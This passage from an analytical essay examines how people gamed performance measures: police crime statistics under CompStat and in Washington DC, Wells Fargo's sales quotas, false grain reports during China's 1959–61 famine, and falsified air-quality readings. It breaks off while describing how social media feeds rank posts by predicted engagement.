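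To look for manipulation, she used the share of reported rapes that police declared unfounded. Officers can dismiss a rape complaint more easily than most others, because many people wrongly believe that false accusations of rape are common. After adoption, the share rose by 1.9 percentage points, from an average of 6.8 per cent. Better record-keeping might also have raised it, so she ran the same test on car thefts and murders, where better records should have had the same effect. The unfounded share did not change noticeably for either crime. Police also reported solving a larger share of serious crimes, but the extra unfounded cases accounted for more than half of the increase for rape.

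False figures are unlikely to explain her finding on serious crime. If CompStat led police to record fewer crimes, the data should show a fall even where none took place, and she found no fall. But her estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 6,400 fewer serious offences a year in each city to about 6,100 more. In a city with 50,000 such offences, the Brennan Center's estimate of a 10 per cent reduction would mean 5,000 fewer, which is within that range. Her study therefore does not rule out a moderate benefit, though the Brennan Center's estimate may be too high if it partly reflects under-recording.

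The rise in minor arrests is more certain, because an arrest is something the police do rather than something they are told about. Eckhouse points out that half the cities adopted CompStat in 2003 or later, long after tougher policing of disorder had become popular, so a tougher policy introduced alongside CompStat is a less likely explanation for the rise. Some residents want police to deal with public drunkenness or vandalism. But arrests also lead people to lose jobs and make them less willing to ask the police for help, and the extra arrests brought no measurable fall in serious crime to offset these harms.

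### Crime recording in England and Wales

England and Wales have a better independent check on police figures than most American cities do. A large national survey records the crimes people say they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. It shows that crime has fallen by more than half since 1995. But the Office for National Statistics warned in 2013 that police figures for comparable offences had recently been falling about twice as fast as the survey's estimates. In January 2014 the statistics regulator withdrew its official quality mark from the police figures.

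Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary then checked all 43 police forces for its report *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014). Inspectors took crimes that people had reported to the police and looked for the matching records. They estimated that forces failed to record 19 per cent of reported crimes, more than 800,000 a year. The unrecorded share was 26 per cent for sexual offences and 33 per cent for violence. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and judged 664 wrong, including more than 200 that concerned rape.

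Inspectors blamed poor supervision and officers' weak knowledge of the rules as well as targets. But 39 per cent of surveyed staff who made recording decisions said that performance and other pressures were distorting those decisions. The government had scrapped its national policing targets in 2010, so some of the pressure had either continued after they ended or come from local managers.

The inspection led to better recording. Forces now record more than 90 per cent of reported crimes, according to later inspections. As recording improved, recorded violence rose sharply, while the victim survey showed no similar increase. An honest force can therefore look worse than a dishonest one for several years, which is a reason not to judge a force by its recorded crime while it is correcting its figures.

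### The inquiries in Washington, DC

In August 2025 President Trump took control of Washington's police force for a month, saying that crime was out of hand and that officials had manipulated the figures to hide it. Several inquiries followed, and some of the people running them had a political interest in the answer.

Republican staff in Congress interviewed eight current and former district commanders of the Washington, DC police. The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025) accused the police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressuring commanders to manipulate crime data and sometimes directing them to do so. The federal prosecutor's office also found that police had misclassified a significant number of reports, according to the Rapid City Post's *Congressional panel accuses DC police chief of pressuring commanders*. The same article reported Smith's view that nobody had manipulated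 the figures during her tenure. Democrats on the committee replied that commanders had confirmed in the same interviews that violent crime was falling before federal forces arrived, according to FOX 5 DC's *House Oversight Committee report raises allegations about MPD crime data*.

The police department's internal affairs investigation ended in spring 2026. The department has not published the 554-page report, but NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* describes a copy. Investigators accused several officials of pressing officers to record violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences, or of improperly editing reports. The department proposed to dismiss 13 senior officials, whose disciplinary cases were still under way in July. The investigators criticised Smith's treatment of her commanders but, unlike the congressional Republicans, did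 not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime.

Mayor Muriel Bowser had asked the city's inspector general to investigate. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of controls between 2015 and 2025. The department had closed its independent review unit around 2013 and never replaced it. Authorised users could change an approved report's classification without telling the officer who wrote it, and nobody routinely checked the log of changes. In August 2025 a supervisor had three burglaries entered under a single number, apparently by mistake, and the error was discovered only because a dispatcher asked about it.

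The Associated Press noted that the inspector general's report did not indicate fraud or intent (Fields (2026), in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*). This does not clear the department, because the inspectors examined its safeguards but did not test whether past figures were accurate. Some staff told the inspectors that supervisors had influenced crime classifications to match the trends they wanted.

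None of the inquiries shows that the fall in crime was false. Homicides in the city dropped from 274 in 2023 to 187 in 2024, before the federal intervention, and to 126 in 2025. As in New York, officials seem to have distorted the figures while crime was actually falling. Nobody has published a corrected count, so the extent of the exaggeration is unknown.

The department accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations and is rebuilding an independent review unit. But it declined to compare emergency calls with the resulting crime reports, arguing that call operators are not trained in criminal law and that their descriptions will differ from an officer's. That explains why a call and a report might disagree about the type of crime, but not why a call about a burglary would lead to no report at all. Inspectors in England and Wales found the missing crimes by starting from what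 the public had told the police.

### Clarke's claim about CompStat

Sam Clarke, who writes about risks from AI, discusses CompStat in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), an essay on whether the failure that Christiano describes could become permanent. He grants that CompStat initially made American cities much safer, but suggests that the pressure to improve the numbers plausibly left them less safe than they would have been without CompStat. His reasons are that other successful reforms began at about the same time, and that under-recording and unjust targeting substantially harmed some people.

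He also states that New York's reported crime rate fell 80 per cent in one year, while officers said in interviews that it fell only about 40 per cent. His only source for all of this is a podcast. The department claimed an 80 per cent fall over the whole period since 1990, so the figure almost certainly does not describe a single year. The 40 per cent figure appears to be officers' opinion of the same long decline. Eterno and colleagues did find that 58 per cent of retired officers doubted the 80 per cent figure, but those doubts do not establish the correct one.

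A gap that wide would also require the police to hide two of every three serious offences, reporting only 20 when crime had fallen from 100 offences to 60. The outside review found about one missing grand larceny for every 20 recorded. It could not detect every omission, but homicides fell by 76 per cent on a count that matched death records. Even if the officers were right, a 40 per cent fall would still mean that New York had become much safer.

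Clarke's first reason shows that CompStat may deserve little credit for the fall in crime, but that doesn't mean it did harm. His second reason is stronger, because downgrading plainly made the victims of the 2002 attacks less safe. To conclude that whole cities were less safe, however, we would need to see serious crime rise relative to cities without CompStat. Eckhouse found no change, and the Brennan Center found a fall.

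The evidence better supports a different criticism, that CompStat could have left people worse off without making them more likely to become victims of serious crime. In the typical city, it probably had little effect on serious crime, while police made thousands more minor arrests a year and dismissed more reports of rape. New York may be an exception, because its early use of crime maps could have prevented some offences. In *Juking the Stats*, Moskos (2010) argues that CompStat played a large part in reducing crime there before the department's focus shifted to the numbers themselves. The survey of retired officers is consistent with that shift, but nobody has measured how much of the fall in New York's crime CompStat caused.

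## Production records and sales quotas in companies

Managers can use a number to find out what is going wrong, or to decide whom to reward and whom to dismiss. New York's police used CompStat for both, but the two uses were more separate in two cases from industry. Consultants taught managers in Indian textile mills to use production records to trace faults. Managers at the American bank Wells Fargo ranked, promoted and sometimes dismissed staff according to how many products they sold.

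### The Indian mills

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) describes a randomised trial in 17 family-owned cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai, which averaged about 270 employees. The researchers paid an international consulting firm to spend a month assessing 20 of the firms' plants. At 14 plants, belonging to 11 randomly chosen firms, the consultants stayed another four months to help managers change how they worked. The other six plants, in the remaining six firms, were the comparison group.

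The consultants promoted 38 practices that are routine in American, European and Japanese factories. Few involved collecting new kinds of data, and the main change was that managers began to use the records they had. Before the trial, 93 per cent of the treated plants recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29 per cent reviewed them daily or by type, and none had a standard procedure for acting on them.

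Staff combined each day's defects into a single score that gave serious flaws more weight. If a faulty loom was spoiling cloth, the score rose and managers dealt with the loom at the next day's meeting. Previously, the same fault could continue for weeks because the people who mended the cloth had no way to get the loom repaired. Over longer periods, managers used the records to identify which designs, yarns and machines caused the most trouble. They also logged breakdowns and began to service looms regularly instead of waiting for them to break down.

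The firms held about four months' supply of yarn, and some did not know what they had. Once staff had sorted the yarn and listed it in stock records, managers could sell what nobody needed, send their designers samples of the surplus and order less in future.

*Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organisation IPA, reports final results in which defects fell by roughly half, output rose by 9.4 per cent, and productivity rose by 16.6 per cent within a year. The 2011 version gave estimates of 11 per cent for the productivity gain and 16 per cent for the fall in yarn stocks. The researchers also estimated that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per treated plant. They inferred this from the other improvements because the owners, who admitted to under-reporting profits for tax reasons, would not show them their accounts.

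The trial was small, and the consultants who gave the advice also collected the data. The researchers tried to guard against bias by visiting about every two months to review the figures with the firms' directors. The owners' decisions are more convincing evidence that the gains were real. They copied the new practices to plants where the consultants had not worked, and over the next three years the treated firms opened more plants than the comparison firms. Owners would have had little reason to do either if the gains had appeared only in the records.

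Nine years after the experiment, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Management Interventions Last?* that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. These plants were still well ahead of the comparison plants, and many practices had spread to other plants in the same firms. People most often attributed the dropped practices to managers leaving and directors lacking time. So companies may stop using a number that helps managers find faults when nobody is accountable for it.

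The trial is good evidence that the mills became more productive, but weak evidence about their workers' welfare, because it did not measure whether they were better paid, safer, more tired or more satisfied. Some may have lost work, since part of the estimated profit came from needing fewer people to check and mend cloth, which had occupied 19 per cent of the factories' workforce. On the other hand, tidier factory floors should have reduced accidents, and new plants need staff.

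### Wells Fargo's sales count

Wells Fargo's preferred measure was its cross-sell ratio, the average number of the bank's products held by each customer household. A customer who has chosen a current account, a credit card and a mortgage from one bank probably trusts that bank and would find it inconvenient to leave. The ratio was therefore a reasonable proxy for loyalty and future income as long as customers chose the products themselves.

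Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the regional branches from 2002 and the whole retail division from 2007, understood this condition. In a 2004 email she wrote that a bank that rewarded staff for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble", because it would get empty accounts that added neither revenue nor retention. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from a law firm after the scandal, quotes the email and says that she did not follow her own advice.

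The Wells Fargo directors were partly investigating themselves. The four who oversaw the inquiry included the board's chair and vice-chair and the chair of its risk committee, according to the California State Assembly. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called such inquiries only nominally independent. The directors' report is probably more reliable on what happened in the branches than on how much blame the board deserves.

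Tolstedt's division set sales goals that rose almost every year. Executives called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Managers received daily rankings, and some phoned their branches several times a day to ask for the latest sales. During a campaign called Jump into January, district managers in Los Angeles wore costumes and formed two lines, and branch managers ran between them to write their sales on a whiteboard. Some bankers held back accounts opened in December so they would count in January.

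The bonuses were modest. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Staff who admitted misconduct seldom mentioned the bonuses. They blamed pressure from their managers, and many believed they could lose their jobs if they missed the goals. The investigators confirmed that this sometimes happened but could not establish how often.

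Earlier bad sales also raised later goals. In a hypothetical example, a branch opens 100 accounts in a year, but customers want only 80 of them. The next year's goal is 10 per cent higher, so the branch must open 110. If customers still want only 80, unwanted accounts rise from 20 to 30. Regional managers made this argument repeatedly, but senior executives thought they were merely bargaining for easier goals.

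### How staff gamed the quality checks

The bank did track a measure that could reveal bad sales. This was the funding rate, the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. It fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, and from 2008 the January rate was below the average for the year. Customers can leave an account empty for other reasons, but the trend should have worried anyone using the sales count as a proxy for loyalty.

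From 2010, district managers could lose part of their bonus if their funding rate was too low, and bankers received credit for some sales only if the new account contained money. Some staff responded by moving a customer's money from an existing account into a new one, or by briefly depositing their own, which the bank called simulated funding. Staff also gamed the customer survey. One branch manager falsified customers' phone numbers and told employees to do the same, so that dissatisfied customers could not be reached, and at least 192 numbers disappeared from the records.

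Simulated funding declined after 2013, even though the bank had by then added the funding rate to ordinary bankers' bonus plans. By that time the bank was also looking for fake deposits and had eased its sales goals slightly. The funding rate passed 95 per cent by 2016. The bank's experience suggests that a second measure can help correct a first, but only if someone checks that staff are not faking both.

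### Who was harmed

Wells Fargo's September 2016 settlement identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts that staff might have opened and funded without permission. Including credit cards, the total was as many as 2.1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. In August 2017 the bank extended its review to cover 2009 to 2016 and raised the figure to about 3.5 million, of which some 190,000 had incurred fees. These figures are estimates of suspicious accounts, because nobody could tell from account records alone whether a customer had agreed.

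Most customers lost little or no money directly, since the bank usually closed an empty account within 60 to 90 days. Executives took too much comfort from this because they defined harm as fees and penalties, and until 2015 many believed there was no harm. That definition left out the misuse of customers' personal details and the effect that credit card applications could have on their credit records.

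Employees suffered as well. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for improper sales between January 2011 and March 2016, nearly all from the lower ranks. Some had deceived customers for their own gain, but others said their branch managers had told them to. Honest staff who missed their goals risked poor reviews or dismissal. Annual staff turnover in the division was never below 30 per cent between 2011 and 2015.

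The fake accounts did little to raise the cross-sell ratio, the number that executives cared about. Removing all the unfunded accounts would have reduced the ratio at the end of 2013 from 6.16 products per household to 6.14. Removing the suspected fake deposits and credit cards as well would never have lowered it by more than 0.04. A few extra accounts could decide whether a banker met a daily quota, but they had little effect on an average over millions of households. The calculation does not remove accounts that customers agreed to and funded but did not need, so it understates how much worse the ratio had become as a measure of customer loyalty.

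### The warnings

The bank had evidence of the problem for at least 14 years before it gave up its sales goals.

| Year | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Almost an entire Colorado branch cheated in a sales campaign, and some staff issued debit cards without consent | A task force and ethics training |
| 2004 | An internal report projected 680 cases of gaming that year, up from 63 in 2000, and suggested reducing or ending sales goals | A memo to Tolstedt that left out the report's findings |
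| 2011 | Dismissed staff in California wrote to the chief executive, John Stumpf, that managers condoned cheating across the bank | Another task force |
| 2013 | The Los Angeles Times described fake deposits and intense sales pressure | Lower goals for 2014, but still out of reach |
| 2015 | The Los Angeles City Attorney sued | Consultants began counting suspicious accounts |
| 2016 | Regulators announced settlements and the number of dismissals | The bank ended product sales goals |

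The 2004 report had already concluded that staff cheated because they felt unable to meet their goals otherwise and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. It also noted that two other banks had far fewer such dismissals after revising their incentives.

In 2013, Stumpf learned that the division was dismissing about 1 per cent of its staff each year for improper sales, and he wrongly took this as proof that the other 99 per cent were behaving well. The figure covered only the people the bank had caught, and the bank dismissed different people each year. The bank's auditors were also reassured that the system was finding and dismissing offenders, and did not ask why there were so many.

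Outside supervision was slow too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reviewed its own work in 2017. It acknowledged that it had known in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about gaming at Wells Fargo and had not followed them up properly.

The penalties against the bank grew over several years. It paid $185 million in the 2016 settlements. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its controls. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and admitted that its sales goals had led employees to open millions of accounts without consent or under false pretences. Stumpf accepted a $17.5 million fine and a lifetime ban from banking. Tolstedt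 pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit on growth in June 2025, nearly nine years after the bank had abandoned the goals.

### Quarterly earnings targets

Senior executives also face targets. Analysts publish forecasts of each listed company's quarterly earnings, and a company's share price can drop if its earnings fall just short. Accountants check the earnings figure, which makes it harder to falsify than a branch's sales count. But an executive can legally raise it by cutting spending that would pay off only later.

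John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 American financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80 per cent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed some value, and 78 per cent would give up value to keep earnings smooth. The executives reported what they would be willing to do, so the survey does not show how often they do it or how much it costs.

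In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023), Stephen Terry found that companies that just met analysts' forecasts had slower growth in research spending, and less innovation afterwards, than companies that just missed. Managers who just missed were paid less. Companies just above and just below the forecast should otherwise be similar, so the simplest explanation is that some companies met it by cutting research.

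Terry then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that this pressure slows growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers welfare by about 1 per cent. The effect on growth is too small to notice in a given year, but after 50 years it would leave the economy about 2.5 per cent smaller. The loss is hidden because nobody can point to the inventions that companies did not make. The estimate depends heavily on the model, in which the targets also restrain managers who would otherwise spend shareholders' money on their own interests. A company that simply dropped the targets might therefore waste money in other ways.

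### Finding faults and punishing people

Numbers may help when managers use them to find faults and do harm when managers use them to reward and dismiss, because rewards and dismissals give workers a reason to misreport. A weaver gains nothing by hiding a faulty loom if reporting it only leads to a repair, whereas a banker who honestly reports low sales may lose a job.

The mills do not fit the first half of this rule perfectly. The consultants also recommended performance-based rewards for workers and managers, and IPA attributes part of the improvement in efficiency and attendance to these rewards. Better records also made it harder for plant managers to steal, so owners felt able to delegate more decisions. The fall in defects is easier to attribute to finding faults, because it began about five weeks into the programme and owners generally started with quality and stock control before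 changing how they managed people. But the trial tested all 38 practices as a package, so it cannot isolate the effect of the records.

The mills and the bank also differed in ways unrelated to punishment. Anyone who inspects cloth can see its flaws, and looms record output automatically. An account opening, like the clicks that technology companies count as engagement, is poor evidence that the customer benefited, and at Wells Fargo the banker who needed the sale also created the record of it. The bank also deliberately set goals that were out of reach for half of its regions. Any of these differences could help to explain why one case went well and the other badly. How the cases came to attention also matters, since the mills volunteered for an experiment and the bank is known for a scandal.

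Rewards also worked in one well-known case. In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), the economist Edward Lazear studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, as it switched from hourly wages to pay for each windscreen fitted. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent, about half of it because the same people did more work. Fitters could have rushed the job, but the company could trace a faulty windscreen to its installer, who had to replace it without extra pay. Wells Fargo's bankers, by contrast, got credit for an account on the day they opened it, and most of those who opened useless ones were never held responsible.

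## Reported grain output and the Chinese famine of 1959–61

Most of Wells Fargo's false accounts cost customers little because they existed only on paper. False harvest reports in China in the late 1950s did far more harm. Local officials overstated how much grain had been harvested, and the state took its share of the reported amount from the smaller real harvest. The famine that followed killed more people than any other in history.

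Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million (Ansley Coale, 1981) to 45 million (Frank Dikötter, 2010). Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, cite both, along with a middle figure of 30 million from Judith Banister (1987). Researchers still disagree. He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, put the toll at over 30 million, while Rothschild (2025), in *State Repression and Selective Expression*, writes of as many as 45 million. These totals usually count deaths above the number in normal years, so they depend on which years a researcher treats as normal and how many deaths went unrecorded.

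Later censuses provide an independent check on the famine's severity, because officials in 1960 could not have altered them. In a sample from the 2000 census, He and Wu found that the groups born in famine years were 26 per cent smaller than those born just before. This difference does not give an exact death toll, because famine reduces births as well as killing infants.

### The race to report record harvests

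In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly and increase its harvests. Officials had reason to fear voicing doubts, because the Anti-rightist Campaign of 1957–58 branded nearly half a million people as enemies of the regime, and criticism of the state's grain policy was one of the main grounds for accusation. Mao also promoted enthusiasts, while cautious provincial leaders lost their posts.

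Local officials competed to please Mao by announcing record yields, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. The record claimed for rice rose from the equivalent of about 24 tonnes per hectare in July 1958 to about 450 tonnes by early September, according to Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*.

Each false report made the next one more likely. Newspapers celebrated reported record harvests, so an official who reported an ordinary one appeared to lack enthusiasm, and the more his neighbours exaggerated, the worse he looked. Officials who had announced an enormous harvest one year also found it hard to admit to a normal one the next.

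All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures exaggerated their 1958 output, by between 13 per cent (Jilin) and 308 per cent (Shandong). National leaders knew the reports were too high and tried to correct for this. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that the harvest was about 425 million tonnes after allowing for exaggeration, and 375 million at worst. The true figure was about 200 million. Unlike the lender in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, China's leaders badly underestimated the manipulation.

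The best-known study of officials' careers in the famine is unreliable. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces led by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. It reported that alternates took about 3 per cent more excess grain, and that political rank explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate. The journal that published it later warned that possible errors make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable (American Political Science Review, 2023). *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) instead compared officials ranked just above and just below the line between the two groups, and again found that alternates took more grain.

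He and Wu provide better evidence that fear influenced officials. They compared about 1,400 counties before and after 1958. Where the Anti-rightist Campaign had punished more people, officials were more likely to announce record yields in the national press and to leave villagers with less grain than they needed. Death rates also rose more in these counties. Their estimates imply that a county with 226 victims of the campaign would have a famine death rate about 8 per cent higher than a county with 55. The result held in counties where the party secretary changed after the campaign, which is evidence against the possibility that a zealous local leader caused both the punishments and the deaths.

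### From false reports to empty granaries

Peasants could not easily protect themselves from a mistaken quota. By the late 1950s they farmed collectively, ate in communal kitchens, and could not legally store or trade their own grain or move elsewhere. After each autumn harvest the state took grain for cities, exports and reserves, and villagers lived on the rest.

From 1955 to 1957, the government fixed each area's quota for three years based on past yields. According to Fan and colleagues, in 1958 it began basing quotas on the coming year's estimated harvest, so exaggerated yields led directly to higher quotas.

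Suppose a village harvests 100 units of grain and needs 70 to live, and the state takes 30 per cent of reported output. If officials report the harvest accurately, the village keeps exactly what it needs. The table shows what happens if officials exaggerate, if the harvest falls by 15 per cent (as China's did in 1959), or both.

| True harvest | How the state sets its share | Grain taken | Grain left |
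|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% of an honest report of 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 100 | 30% of a false report of 150 | 45 | 55 |
| 85 | Quota fixed from last year's true harvest of 100 | 30 | 55 |
| 85 | 30% of a false report of 150 | 45 | 40 |

In this example, a false report in a good year therefore does as much damage as an outdated quota in a bad one. Saving the village after a poor harvest would require both an honest report and a smaller share for the state. If the village truthfully reported 85 but the state's share stayed the same, the state would still take 25.5 and leave 59.5.

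The actual policy made exaggeration even more dangerous. He and Wu cite evidence that the government told officials to collect 80 to 90 per cent of any surplus. A village that harvests 100 units of grain and needs 70, but reports 150, seems to have a surplus of 80. If the state takes 80 per cent of that, it removes 64 units and leaves only 36.

Between 1957 and 1959, the amount of grain the state took rose by 40 per cent, while output fell by 13 per cent. When officials could not find the grain they had reported, they accused peasants of hiding it, searched their homes and withheld their rations.

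The false figures also reduced the next harvest. Leaders were so worried about what to do with the supposed surplus that Mao proposed planting less grain. The area sown fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959, while yields also fell.

### Famine despite sufficient food

Even after the state took its share of the poor 1959 harvest, the countryside as a whole had enough food to prevent mass starvation. Using output figures that the government corrected after Mao's death, Meng and colleagues estimate that rural people kept about 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that a person needed 804 calories a day to avoid death, and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy child development. The state would have had to take 73 per cent of the harvest, several times the recorded share, for the average to fall below the survival level.

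The famine therefore depended on how unevenly the remaining food was distributed. Deaths were highest in places that normally grew the most grain per person, the opposite of what a simple shortage would produce. Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the state set quotas. It took a larger share from productive areas and set the amounts in advance, often based on harvests from two or more years earlier.

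In their example, region A normally grows 250 tonnes of grain, region B grows 170, and a city grows none. Each needs 100 tonnes to survive. To feed the city, the state sets fixed quotas of 106 tonnes for A and 29 for B. In a bad year, both harvests fall by a fifth, to 200 and 136. That is still enough food for everyone, and nobody lies about the harvest. But once the quotas are taken, the city has about 135 tonnes and B has 107, while A has only 94 and starves, although it grew far more than B.

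To estimate the effect of inflexible grain quotas, Meng and colleagues projected each province's output from its past harvests and compared the projection with its actual output. Death rates were higher in provinces where output fell further below the projection. They calculate that inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths. They treat false reports as a complementary cause, because exaggeration raises the harvest planners expect and so widens the gap between expected and actual output.

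Fan and colleagues object that the quotas were less rigid than this suggests. After floods in 1954, for example, the state cut the amount it took from Hubei province from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent grain in. Quotas did not fall where harvests did only in 1959 and 1960, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the government not knowing the true harvests. But the comparison with 1954 is imperfect, because a flood is much harder to hide than a poor harvest. Both accounts can be partly right, since a system that is slow to adjust needs accurate reports even more than a fast one does.

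### How much the false numbers explain

*Falling harvests* were necessary for a famine on this scale, but bad luck only partly explains them. The government at first blamed the weather. In 1962 Liu Shaoqi, then China's president, attributed 30 per cent of the disaster to nature and 70 per cent to human error, according to the encyclopedia article *Great Chinese Famine*. Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61 per cent of the fall in output to policies that moved resources out of farming and took too much grain from peasants. About 41 million farm workers, a fifth of the total, left agriculture between 1957 and 1958.

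Collectivization and coercion help explain why a poor harvest was so deadly. Collective farming weakened people's reasons to work, and the ban on private food reserves and trade removed their usual protection against hunger. Officials searched homes for hidden grain and took what was left. False reports gave them a pretext, because a village that had announced a huge harvest and could not deliver it appeared to be hoarding. But the state could seize food whether or not the figures were accurate.

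Exports were a small part of total output, but the exported grain could have saved many lives had it stayed in China. Net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes in 1959, more than in any other year of the 1950s and 1960s. This grain would have fed about 22 million people for a year at the level needed for heavy labour, by the calorie standards Meng and colleagues use. The government would have had less reason to export so much if it had known the true size of the harvest.

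*Ideology* is the hardest cause to measure. Meng and colleagues compared provinces on several signs of political radicalism, such as the share of people eating in communal kitchens, and found that these explained little of the difference in death rates. The most productive provinces were, if anything, less radical. But a comparison between provinces cannot show the effect of a nationwide campaign, and without Mao's campaign officials would not have competed to report record harvests.

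No study isolates the effect of the false reports. The closest estimate, by Kasahara and Li and cited by He and Wu, is that excess deaths in 1960 would have been 27 per cent lower if the state had kept its 1957 policy for collecting grain. Honest reports alone would not have achieved all of that reduction, because the state also wanted more grain for cities and exports. But false reports also reduced planting and delayed relief, which the estimate does not cover. The 27 per cent cannot be added to the 32 to 43 per cent for inflexible quotas, because the two overlap.

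The false output figures were probably a major cause of the deaths, but they were not the only one. They did so much harm mainly because the state seized food based on them and left villages no other source. If the exaggerated figures had affected only officials' promotions, they would have been an ordinary case of gaming a measure.

### Why relief came so late

Earlier relief could have saved many people. Fan and colleagues put deaths at about 4 million in 1959, 10 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961. State granaries held 16.5 million tonnes of grain in 1960, but large-scale relief did not arrive until 1961.

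The government had closed off most of the ways in which it might have discovered the truth:

- It had shut private grain markets, so there were no rising prices to signal a shortage.
- It controlled the newspapers, which were busy celebrating record harvests.
- Local officials staged the tours on which national leaders inspected the countryside.
- The national statistics bureau had no local offices of its own and relied on bureaus that local governments controlled. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever farm figures would please their leaders, but to keep the real ones in case the central government asked for them later.

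Punishing critics did further damage. In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap and its false yields in a letter to Mao, who purged him. Other officials saw this and continued to report high output. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, local leaders stopped refugees from leaving so that the news would not spread. Mao learned of the famine there in October 1960. He sent his own bodyguards to their home villages to find out what was happening, apparently because he no longer trusted his colleagues' reports.

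It is unclear how much the leadership knew before then. Fan and colleagues found that from 1959 provincial officials returned more grain to the countryside in the provinces where the famine was worse, so these officials evidently knew about it. The central government did not reduce what it took from the worst-hit provinces until 1961. This suggests that it did not know, but leaders who knew and refused to act would have done the same. A few local officials did report shortages in 1959, and the central government told them to find their own solutions. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, concludes from state archives that the Great Leap's failure was quickly evident and that officials deliberately ignored it. The leadership therefore probably had enough warning to investigate, even if it did not know the scale of the famine.

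According to Meng and colleagues, the government began correcting its policies in the summer of 1960 by sending recent migrants back to their villages and cutting city rations. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and imported 5.8 million tonnes. It also allowed households to cook for themselves and grow some of their own food again.

The most lasting change was a cut in the state's share of the harvest, from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965. A lower share makes errors less dangerous even if officials continue to lie. In the worst row of the table, where the village harvests 85 units and reports 150, a state taking 10 per cent would collect 15 and leave the 70 that people need.

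### Automated air-quality monitors

Half a century later, Chinese officials again had reason to falsify a number that their superiors used to judge them. In VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020), the economist Guojun He explains that the central government set targets for reducing air pollution and rewarded local governments for meeting them, but let local governments report their own progress. The government then automated the monitoring, on different days in different cities.

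In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone, He and colleagues used the staggered dates to test the earlier readings of PM10, airborne particles small enough to inhale. The air should not become dirtier on the day a city automates its monitors, so a sudden jump in reported PM10 suggests that the old figures were too low. Across 654 comparisons of readings before and after the change, reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher.

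Falsification seems to have been common. The American Economic Association's summary of the study reports an estimated increase in more than 70 per cent of cities, though only 33 of these increases were statistically significant. New equipment might give higher readings than old equipment even without cheating. But Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was greater in poorer cities, which a change of equipment would not easily explain.

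The false readings had probably harmed people as well as misled the government. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches predict purchases well. Many residents had apparently been doing too little to protect themselves because they thought the air was cleaner than it was. Automation gave residents more accurate readings without relying on local officials to report bad news about themselves.

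## Engagement and approval scores in social media and chatbots

Automating China's air monitors helped because airborne particles are themselves harmful, so an accurate count gave residents most of what they needed to know. Social media companies also keep accurate automatic records of every click, reply and second of viewing time. But these records show what people did, and people can spend an hour on something that does them no good. This activity, which the companies call engagement, is the proxy, and the underlying outcome is whether people are better off for using the product. Machine learning raises the proxy directly, without managers having to pressure staff.

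### How a feed ranks posts

A feed is the stream of posts a user scrolls through. When someone opens the app, software estimates how likely that person is to react to each available post in various ways. In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting, replying, playing a video and spending at least two minutes on a post, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The software multiplies each probability by a weight that reflects how much the company values that reaction, then adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals appear at the top of the feed.

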